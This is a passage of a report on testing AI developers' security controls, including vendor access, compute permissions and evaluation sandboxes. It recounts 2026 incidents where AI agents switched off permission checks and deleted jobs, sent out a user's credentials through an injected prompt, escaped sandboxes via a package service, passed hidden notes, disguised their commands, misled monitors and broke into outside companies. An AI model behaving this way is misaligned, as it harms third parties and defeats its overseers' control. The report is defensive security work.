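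Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Access controls fall under the second kind. The researchers warn against relying on documentation alone and cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had documented its risks and its incident-response procedures, but it left known flaws unrepaired and intruders exploited them.

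They compare four audit frequencies. Annual audits are normal in high-risk areas, but findings about a fast-growing AI company may be out of date within months. Quarterly or half-yearly audits give more current findings but take so much staff time that few industries use them. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks and gives less assurance. Continuous auditing uses software to find problems almost as they happen, but it costs a lot to set up and needs its own supervision.

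Gomez and colleagues expect findings about access controls and logging to stay valid longer than findings about models, because companies change their infrastructure deliberately while attackers keep inventing new ways to manipulate models. That is probably true of a control's design but less true of its settings, which often change without anyone intending it. Auditors could therefore check once a year whether the developer has the right tests, while the tests themselves run every day.

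An auditor might pick 20 passed tests from the last quarter and repeat them from different machines, with a receiver that the security team doesn't know about. The auditor could also trace a few failed tests through to their repair and compare the list of exceptions with what the board was told. These checks would reveal whether the team had exempted its own test traffic from the rules or stopped running a test that kept failing, neither of which would be likely to show on a daily dashboard the team had built.

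Deciding who should do this work is harder. A company's own employees know its systems and can keep sensitive information in-house, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm is easier to accept as independent, but it may know the systems less well and need to take sensitive information elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor inside the company who can bring in specialists. They cite the research organisation METR's outside review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

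That approach would be weaker for data-movement controls, because a company can answer honestly about every route it knows of, and the dangerous one may be a route it has forgotten. An auditor of these controls needs to send traffic. The auditor's account also becomes a risk, because anyone who can read every log and exception has a list of the company's weakest points. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve, and testers should include those limits in their routine.

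The proposal is based on experience in other industries and on reasoning about AI companies, so nobody yet knows how many faults an internal auditor would find at a developer that already tests itself daily, and the number might be small. The case for an internal auditor is still fairly strong, because a board that hears only from the security team cannot find out whether the tests are poor.

### Hard caps or software controls

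All this testing is expensive, so a control that needs very little of it would be attractive. A slow physical connection comes close, because it has no allowlist to update and an administrator can't raise its speed through software.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes special buildings for running finished models, with strict partitions and data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. The designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts meet their specifications, and would give each part as few features as possible. Diodes can't close every route out, because the service still has to send its answers, but they can stop a thief from sending data back along the route that brings requests in.

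RAND thinks developers could build these centres now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that they would not suit most other uses. The centres have fixed software and limited connections, and few people can enter. Most retesting follows a change, so fixed software is a large part of why the centres would need less testing, but it also means that a research team that rewrites its code daily could not work there.

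Even the simplest hardware cap needs testing. Engineers have to measure it after installation and repairs, and look for ways around it, such as a second cable a contractor fitted for maintenance. They also have to recalculate how much protection the cap gives whenever the developer puts a smaller model in the enclave or someone publishes a better way to compress weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls if the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

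The encrypted drives in the SL5 design are the most obvious way around the cap. A single drive carried by courier can hold an entire model, and its protection depends on a procedure involving keys, signatures and people. Testers could request a drive with only one of the required approvals, or put a dummy checkpoint on a drive whose paperwork lists something else. They could also remove a drive from the inventory and measure how long it takes someone to ask where it is. If nobody runs these tests, a very good cap may simply lead a thief to take the model out on a drive instead.

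Software controls are easier to fit to real work. They can let one team reach a code library and block another team, open a route for an afternoon, and distinguish an ordinary answer from a suspicious file. They also work on developers' existing networks. But every change can introduce a fault, and on a fast network no realistic test schedule will find it soon enough, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 1 TB in about 13 minutes.

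The best argument for using both a hardware cap and regular tests is that the cap gives engineers time to fix what the tests find. Suppose the cap ensures that stealing a useful copy of the weights takes at least 20 days, and a software change leaves open a forbidden route that is still subject to the cap. If a weekly test finds the route and engineers close it within two days, it has been open for at most nine days, and a thief has copied less than half of what they need. The repair interrupts the theft even if nobody has noticed it. Without the cap, even an hourly test would be far too slow.

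The calculation works only if the weekly test tries the route that is open, so the cap gives testers more time, but their tests still need wide coverage. A developer with limited money should probably put hardware caps around the few places that hold weights and have little legitimate outbound traffic, and use software controls with frequent tests everywhere else.

A cap on data volume does little to protect the research methods behind a model. RAND counts 44 ways to steal these methods, and considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A cap also does little to contain an agent, which needs only a few kilobytes to break into someone else's computer. A physically isolated network would keep the agent off the internet, but the agent could still start unauthorised work inside the network, and only a compute-access control could stop that.

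## Spring 2026: testing who and what can use computing power

By spring 2026, developers were giving agents a lot of access to their internal systems. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access had since become routine.

### More accounts and more jobs

An engineer who starts a few jobs a day from one account is fairly easy to check. An agent is harder to check because it can work all night, start sub-agents and submit jobs through each of them. If 2,000 employees each start five agents a day and every agent gets a temporary account, the developer creates 10,000 accounts a day, and most of them will be gone before a weekly test runs. As with machines, testers have to start with the templates and then sample the live accounts.

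Letting agents use their owners' accounts would avoid this, but the logs would no longer show whether a person or an agent had acted. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gives each session a token with narrower rights than the user has. Administrators can revoke the token without locking the user out. A developer could issue similar tokens to agents on its clusters.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers list every model they use internally, including versions without safeguards, and assess which internal systems each one can reach. Testers could use the same list to decide which agents to test first.

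Asking a person to approve each action is a weak control. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they received more requests. The company then built an automatic mode that stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an agent that got past both kinds of check. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because its instructions were outdated, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed the problem only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm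 this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on.

Logging an action doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it, either. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, deleted many cluster jobs by mistake. Monitoring software flagged both incidents, but a second filter focused on more serious risks probably kept the flags from reaching a researcher.

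A rule about who may start jobs would not have prevented any of these deletions, so testers should also try to delete other people's jobs. On Slurm, a job scheduler common in research clusters, ordinary users can cancel only their own jobs. But Kubernetes usually grants permissions for a whole namespace, a named section of the cluster, so an agent that can delete its own jobs there can also delete other users' jobs. An engineer can check this with two test accounts and a dummy job.

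### Anthropic's hardening effort

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research, when necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its security risks were growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's use of agents had outgrown its traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

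About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work for the effort, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

One result was that fewer people and programs had standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. To test this, an engineer can try to open a dummy weights file from an account that lost this access. The file should not open until someone approves the attempt, and it should stop opening when the approval expires.

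Anthropic also set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Without that check, a service may accept any request from inside the network. A tester should send each service a request with no identity, one with an expired identity, and one with the valid identity of a service that doesn't need access. The last is the most important, because a service may verify a caller's identity without checking its permissions.

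The company also retired old configurations and shared services. Testers can try the old addresses and logins and search for scripts that still refer to them, since outdated instructions led to the unmonitored agent's deletions.

These changes were sensible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were before and after, or what the exit criteria were. The August risk report lists further controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls on that list, so readers can't tell whether the hourly rule has exceptions.

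### Accounts at outside vendors

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped them work out where to find Mythos.

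Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating, and CBS News reported in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* that the company had found no compromise of its own systems.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same incident, though some details differ. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which programs use to call a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of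 a tip from an outsider. Nobody took model weights.

Two weeks is 336 hours, so responding faster after the tip would have made almost no difference, and Anthropic needed to detect the access sooner. A tester could have looked for this weakness by giving a contractor's account permission to use one model and then using it to request others, including unannounced models whose addresses followed the company's usual pattern. The server should refuse these requests even when the tester guesses the address correctly, and someone at the developer should get an alert.

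David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the selected companies had probably received access to Mythos. Even if each person had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak among 5,000 people that month would be 39%. A developer can't remove that risk by testing its own clusters, so it needs contracts that let it test vendors' accounts, and alerts for unusual use of those accounts.

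Anthropic found a longer-lasting fault in the platforms its vendors used. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 vendor staff. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. A single harmless request from a vendor's account, designed to trigger the filters, would have exposed the fault, but a test from a customer's account probably would not have.

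Outside suppliers' software also needs testing. In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral tried to break into Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days, then its AI agents found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Agents like these could make adversarial tests much cheaper to repeat, if testers can keep them within the agreed limits.

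### Six requests that should fail

A developer can test for the most obvious failures of compute-access controls with six forbidden requests. Each needs a matching permitted request, as in the transfer tests, to show that the forbidden one didn't fail because the system was broken.

| Forbidden request | Expected result | A misleading pass |
|---|---|---|
| Use an expired credential | The service refuses it | The login page refuses it, but an open notebook still accepts commands |
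| Take on another team's role | The cloud provider refuses | The tester can't switch roles, but can start a machine that runs under the other team's role |
| Start an unapproved job | The scheduler rejects it | The tester can log in to the machine directly and run the same program |
| Exceed a processor quota | The scheduler rejects or holds the job | The job waits only because the cluster is full |
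| Have an agent exceed its owner's rights | The system refuses the agent's request | The model declines to try, so the control never acts |
| Use the access of someone who has left | Every login and key fails | The main account is closed, but a key that the person made for a script still works |

A person can keep their cloud access after their account is closed. On AWS, a temporary session under a role can last up to 12 hours. Closing the account prevents new sessions, but an existing one keeps working until it expires, unless an administrator also blocks sessions issued before a certain time. The tester should therefore open a session before closing the account, because a test that only tries a new login afterward would miss this problem.

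Kubernetes has a command that reports whether an account may create a job. The command checks only the permission rules, so the tester must also submit a small job to test the later controls that enforce quotas or restrict which software can run. Anyone who can create a job in a namespace can normally run it under any service account there, including ones with wider permissions. To test this, the tester submits a harmless job under a more powerful account and has it try to read a dummy file that only that account can open.

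Kubernetes checks quotas when someone creates a job, so lowering a quota doesn't affect jobs that are already running. Slurm can store limits in its database without enforcing them, because enforcement is a separate setting, so an auditor who saw the right limits there could wrongly conclude that they worked. Slurm also normally holds a job that exceeds its limit instead of rejecting it, so the tester has to read the reason Slurm gives for the delay.

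On a Slurm cluster, the tester should also request one processor on a machine that has eight and try to use a second. The tester should then try to log in directly to a machine where they have no job. Both attempts should fail. If administrators have not restricted each job to its assigned devices, a job can use processors it was not assigned. Slurm offers a module that blocks the direct logins, but administrators have to install it.

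Notebooks keep running after the researcher closes the browser, often with credentials loaded hours earlier, so the expired-credential test should run inside an open notebook as well as at the login page. On build runners, the weak point is often the cloud role that a build uses to publish its results. If the role accepts any request from the build service, another customer's project on the same service may be able to use it. An engineer can test this from an empty project, and should also check whether an outsider's proposed code change can run on a build machine before anyone approves it.

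An engineer testing an agent's permissions should first send the forbidden requests from an ordinary script that uses the agent's credentials. A capable model can then use the same credentials to look for less obvious ways around the controls. Even if every request fails, the agent may still be able to do harm with permissions it shares with its owner. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to read the file containing the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The colleague was allowed to read that file, so a test that looked only for actions beyond the owner's permissions would have missed the theft. Agents should have fewer permissions than their owners, and testers should confirm that the agents cannot read credential files.

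The test for departing employees works best with an invented employee. The tester gives this person a typical set of accounts, opens a notebook, creates an API key, and starts a long job and an agent. The personnel department then processes the departure as usual, without knowing that it is a test. The tester tries every access route one minute, one hour and one day later. If there is a good reason to let the long job continue, someone else has to take responsibility for it.

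Trying six requests on each of five kinds of system takes 30 tests, which a script can run every night. Adding roles and vendors quickly increases the number of tests, but pairwise testing can keep it manageable.

### Comparing job records with processor activity

These tests cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. Reconciliation can find work that used another route, because it compares the scheduler's job records with telemetry, the measurements from the processors themselves. Processor activity without a matching job needs an explanation.

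For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), researchers measured each processor in a large academic cluster once a second, then used timestamps and allocation records to match each measurement to a Slurm job. They discarded measurements they couldn't match reliably. That is reasonable for a study of energy use, but a security team should keep those measurements because unauthorised work would be among them.

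Suppose a cluster of 10,000 processors records 201,000 busy processor-hours in a day, and the scheduler had assigned jobs for 200,000 of them. The other 1,000 hours equal about 42 processors running all day. But a 1% error in the measured total would be 2,010 hours, about twice the gap, so the totals can't show whether anything is wrong.

Comparing each processor separately works much better. A 1% error over a day is about 14 minutes, so 42 processors that ran for 24 hours without a job would be obvious. An intruder could still hide by spreading the 1,000 hours over the whole cluster, using only six minutes a day on each processor. To detect that, the engineers would have to reduce the error or look for repeated short bursts.

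They also shouldn't compare busy hours with all the hours the scheduler assigned, because assigned processors are sometimes idle. A thousand idle hours on authorised jobs would offset a thousand hours of unauthorised work, so the totals would match.

The result depends on how the test measures processor activity. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, found that Nvidia's standard utilisation figure can read 100% when a job uses just one of the 108 computing units in an A100 processor. The figure can therefore reveal activity on a processor that should be idle. But if an intruder shares a processor with a light authorised job, the figure may already be at 100% and so would not rise. The study used a finer measure, which counts activity across the units and would show the increase.

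Some gaps have harmless causes. Engineers run health checks between jobs and take machines out of the scheduler for repair, and clocks on different machines differ by a few seconds. The developer needs records of the health checks and repairs, or staff will get used to unexplained gaps and stop investigating them.

To test reconciliation, an engineer can run an approved program outside the scheduler for an hour and see whether the system identifies the machine. Shorter runs then show how much unauthorised work the system would miss. The engineer should also turn off telemetry on one machine. If the system treats missing data as a sign that the processor is idle, an intruder with administrative access could hide work by turning telemetry off.

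An intruder might also falsify the telemetry. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current processors provide little telemetry that an inspector can trust if a resourceful adversary controls the machine. It proposes inferring activity from the timing and memory behaviour of test calculations instead. A developer that owns its data centre can use a simpler method, which is to check the electricity meter. At 700 watts each, 42 processors draw about 29 kilowatts. This would be hard to see in the power use of the whole cluster, but obvious in a few racks that the scheduler listed as empty.

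### Emergency access, shared accounts and hidden work

Some staff need a way into the cluster when the identity service fails, so emergency accounts have to bypass the normal approval process. Removing them could turn a short outage into a long one. A developer can test them in a planned drill a few times a year, with the identity service disconnected from a small part of the cluster. The account should work, its use should trigger an alert to someone other than the user, and its password should be changed afterwards. If the alert depends on the identity service, it will fail during the outages the account is meant for.

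Shared accounts weaken nearly every test in the table. When ten researchers know one password, nobody can tell from the log which of them started a job, and closing a departing researcher's own account leaves the shared one open. If older software can't support individual accounts, the developer can make each person log in to a gateway that holds the password, and test whether anyone can reach the software without going through the gateway.

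Even with individual accounts, one person's work can be hard to follow through the logs because each system may identify them differently. The identity service may record an email address, Slurm a username, Kubernetes a service account and the cloud provider a temporary session. To test this, an engineer can submit a job with a unique label and ask a colleague to trace it back to a person using only the logs. If this takes a whole day, the developer will have trouble investigating a real incident quickly.

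The hardest case is unauthorised work inside an authorised job. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) recounts how researchers were caught in 2014 mining digital currency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. A researcher who does this from a valid account, within quota, passes every permission check, and the job records match the telemetry. The usual statistics on processor and memory use give little indication of which program ran.

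*Catch Me If You Can* uses a rack's electricity consumption to identify the kind of work it is doing. This could help distinguish mining from model training, but an unapproved training run may look almost the same as an approved one. Allowing only signed code, as the SL5 draft does in its weight enclaves, would be a stronger control, but it would not suit most research.

A developer could instead review a random sample of jobs and compare each job's code with its stated purpose. If it runs 50,000 jobs a day and reviews 1% of them, staff have to read 500, and someone who runs ten unauthorised jobs has about a 90% chance that none of them is reviewed. An AI model could read all 50,000, but testers would have to plant unauthorised jobs among them to find out how many it misses.

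## July 2026: two developers find that their test environments were not sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models taking hacking tests had got onto the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. The tests measured how well a model could attack software, so both developers had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have, and containment depended mainly on the sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct internet connections, but its models got out through a service that the sandbox allowed. Anthropic did not know that the test environments it used were connected to the internet.

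### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit flaws in software. They could install software packages only through a service inside OpenAI's network, which downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement partly to keep sandboxes from contacting outside sites directly.

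On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited flaws in the package service, which had its own internet connection, and sent its requests through that service. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass their tasks. They got in by exploiting flaws in the platform's software and using login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

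OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists warnings going back to May. Agents had begun using the package service to leave notes for each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the service, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it went down. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

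OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. If those attempts had been treated as a retest, the result would have been a pass. OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, an agent got through.

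The alert that finally led OpenAI to the problem came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and took control of a machine that ran the package service.

### Anthropic and its evaluation partner

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. All three took place in environments from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations.

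Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The techniques were basic, such as trying weak passwords and reading pages that needed no login.

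In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that the incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The discovery brought the total to seven runs.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known case | Internet access through the package service on 26 May | Break-in during January |
| What started the main investigation | An alert on 19 July | OpenAI's announcement, with the review starting on 23 July |
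| Evaluations stopped | From 19 July, with new ExploitGym runs fully blocked by 20 July | 23 July |
| Affected organisations contacted | Hugging Face on 20 July | First three incidents on 27 July, though one organisation was hard to reach |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July, with the fourth incident in September |

Anthropic wrote that either company could have checked every internet route before the exercises began, watched the logs live, or reviewed transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Irregular built the environments, so it was probably better placed to test them. But Anthropic wrote the prompt, and its staff could have tested the statement "you have no internet access" before giving it to a model. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for any shared environment, because otherwise each side can assume that the other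 has checked.

### Which tests would have found the faults

A single attempt to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 runs, because that model's container had direct internet access. This is a fairly safe inference from Anthropic's description.

The check would have been less reliable for the other three incidents. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached it through other machines in the exercise that had internet access. A tester who tried only the model's own container could have recorded a pass in all three cases. The tester would have needed to repeat the attempt from every machine in the exercise and with every credential the model could find there. Even that would have taken little time compared with the runs, which lasted about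 10 to 34 hours.

OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same connection test. The agent effectively ran that test on 9 July, when the network refused its direct connection, and it still got out. To find the weakness, a tester would have had to attack the package service and look for any request that made it contact an address the tester chose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but that agents combined previously unknown flaws in the service. A test of only the sandbox's network rules could have been accurate and still missed those flaws.

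A much simpler test would have warned OpenAI. One engineer could have written a marked file to the package service from one sandbox while another looked for it from a second. Finding the file would have been a failure, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main message board in July needed only the permissions for installing packages. The test would not have revealed the route to the internet, but it would have shown that thousands of supposedly separate runs shared a place to store messages. The test would also have needed variations, because after the rebuild agents put their messages in folder names instead of files.

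The table below extends the comparison to other kinds of test. Its entries are inferences from the companies' accounts, not test results.

| Test | OpenAI's sandbox | The environments Anthropic used |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network settings | Shows the direct route closed, and a permitted service with its own internet connection | Probably shows the open routes, if the reader has the partner's settings |
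| Try one connection from the model's container | Passes | Exposes the fault in the Opus 4.7 runs, but may pass in the other incidents |
| Try from every machine, with every available credential | Passes if it tries only direct connections | Probably exposes all four incidents' routes |
| Write a file in one run and look for it in another | Exposes the shared message channel | Has little bearing, since each model worked alone |
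| Attack the permitted services | Could expose the way out, given enough skill and time | Unnecessary for finding the open routes |
| Trigger an alert and time the response | Could expose the slow response and poor escalation | Could expose the lack of live monitoring |
| Tell the model to stop when it cannot finish | Could show whether it has a safe way to give up | Exposes the broken stop command in the January incident |

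The bottom row concerns a permitted action that failed. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software kept the stop command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run. An engineer could have tested the command in a minute. The internal research model also lost its target, because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that run from the point where the target disappeared and gave the model a way to quit, it quit within four turns every time.

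Impossible tasks mattered at OpenAI too. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An adversarial test should therefore include tasks with no legitimate solution, since a model that can finish its work legitimately has less reason to look for a way out of the test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

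The size of the test also matters. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and shared what they found. A trial with ten agents over an afternoon could easily have found nothing, so its result would be weak evidence of what thousands of agents would do over a week.

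In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and it took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic. A connection test would have passed because the connection was supposed to work. When internet access is intentional, testers need to check which destinations the model can reach and which actions it can take beyond those its task requires.

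### Why the existing records raised no alarm

The incidents left plenty of evidence. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But investigating a known break-in is much easier than detecting one in ordinary traffic, as a monitoring system must.

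OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often discussed their plans openly, but the estimate was made in hindsight and doesn't show how well the version available at the time would have performed.

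The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the leaders handling the incident on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Testers could check for this kind of failure by planting two related events a week apart, sending them to different teams, and seeing whether anyone connects them. A drill with a single planted alert would not have tested whether the information reached the next team.

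At Anthropic, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had reviewed closely enough. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model had written that the system it was attacking was real. Once staff began looking, they found three incidents in about a day.

Reading a small sample would probably not have been enough. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six that Anthropic later found. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 runs. Searching every run's network log for outside connections would have been a better first step, because software can do that without judging the model's intentions.

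Even a complete review of past runs can miss an open route to the internet if no model tried to use it, because the transcripts could look normal. Trying to connect from inside the environment is therefore a better way to test whether it is sealed, though transcripts are better evidence of what the model did there.

Reviewers can also fail to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's original search relied on an AI agent to find them and missed the set containing the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

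That result is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how much the scan misses. A scan that detected 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, which probably made them easier to find. Planting invented incidents that the scan's designers had not seen would give a better estimate.

Models' explanations can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept writing that the internet was simulated. Without the model's reasoning, the system flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning would have made detection worse in the internal research model's run, where the monitor raised flags only because the model had described the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the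 reasoning would probably catch more, but it would also take more computing and raise more false alarms.

Transcripts may be inaccurate, too. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident and found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. These findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records METR and OpenAI were each describing. Investigators could compare the transcripts with a network log kept outside the sandbox, which would be harder for an agent to alter.

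The METR investigation was also expensive. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the activity. A developer can justify that expense after a serious break-in, but not as a routine alternative to checking a connection beforehand.

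### An operational failure or a limit of isolation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly said in September that the incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. The connections were open, and ordinary testing could have found them.

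SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the lessons of the OpenAI incident are familiar, such as isolating machines that run code and limiting what credentials can do, and that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Some details support this. Many research workloads had shared one login for the package service until early July, and on 19 July agents exploited a publicly known flaw in a machine's operating system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in another run that day, a model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. A check for leftover credentials might have prevented that.

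OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and argued that capable agents can now work around technical controls unless developers add stronger protection. The best evidence for this came after the July rebuild, when engineers had fixed the flaw they knew about and agents almost immediately found another way through the same service. The agents also discovered several flaws that the software's maker hadn't known about. Yearly penetration tests are poorly suited to protecting against thousands of agents that search for flaws all day and share their results.

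Anthropic has since moved partway towards that view. Its September assessment concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. A developer therefore can't count on a model to recognise a broken sandbox and stop. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

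The operational explanation fits Anthropic's open connections well and explains why OpenAI's problem lasted so long after people first noticed it. It is less convincing for OpenAI's repair, because the engineers responded to a known fault and the agents still got out. If a permitted service has its own internet connection, testing each repair will not show that the service has no other flaws. A safer design would give agents a package store with no internet connection, which staff would fill in advance through a separate system. Researchers would sometimes have to wait for a missing package, and testers would still have to check that agents couldn't use the store to exchange messages.

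## August to December 2026: checks before every run and continuous monitoring

After the July break-ins, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models, including those its partners ran, while it added more layers. On 31 August, Anthropic published the rules under which it had resumed the tests. Under these rules, no test could run without several checks that would have exposed the July faults.

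### What has to happen before a run

By default, hacking evaluations now run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox can connect only to the service that runs the model. The keys to that service stay outside the sandbox so the model can't find them and use them for something else. Someone has to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

The one remaining connection, to the model service, needs the closest look because OpenAI's agents got out through a service that their sandbox allowed. A tester can send requests to the model service that are badly formed or contain other web addresses, and watch from outside whether the service contacts anything it shouldn't.

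An evaluation can consist of thousands of runs over several days, so a single check at the start would miss a network change on the second day. A script can repeat the connection attempts before each run and add little to the total machine time. At a minute each, checks before all 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would have taken 98 days of machine time, spread over many machines, and some single runs lasted more than a day. Engineers also need to test the script. They can open a route on purpose and confirm that the run doesn't start. They should then crash the script and confirm the same thing, because the system could fail open, meaning that it starts the run when the check returns no result.

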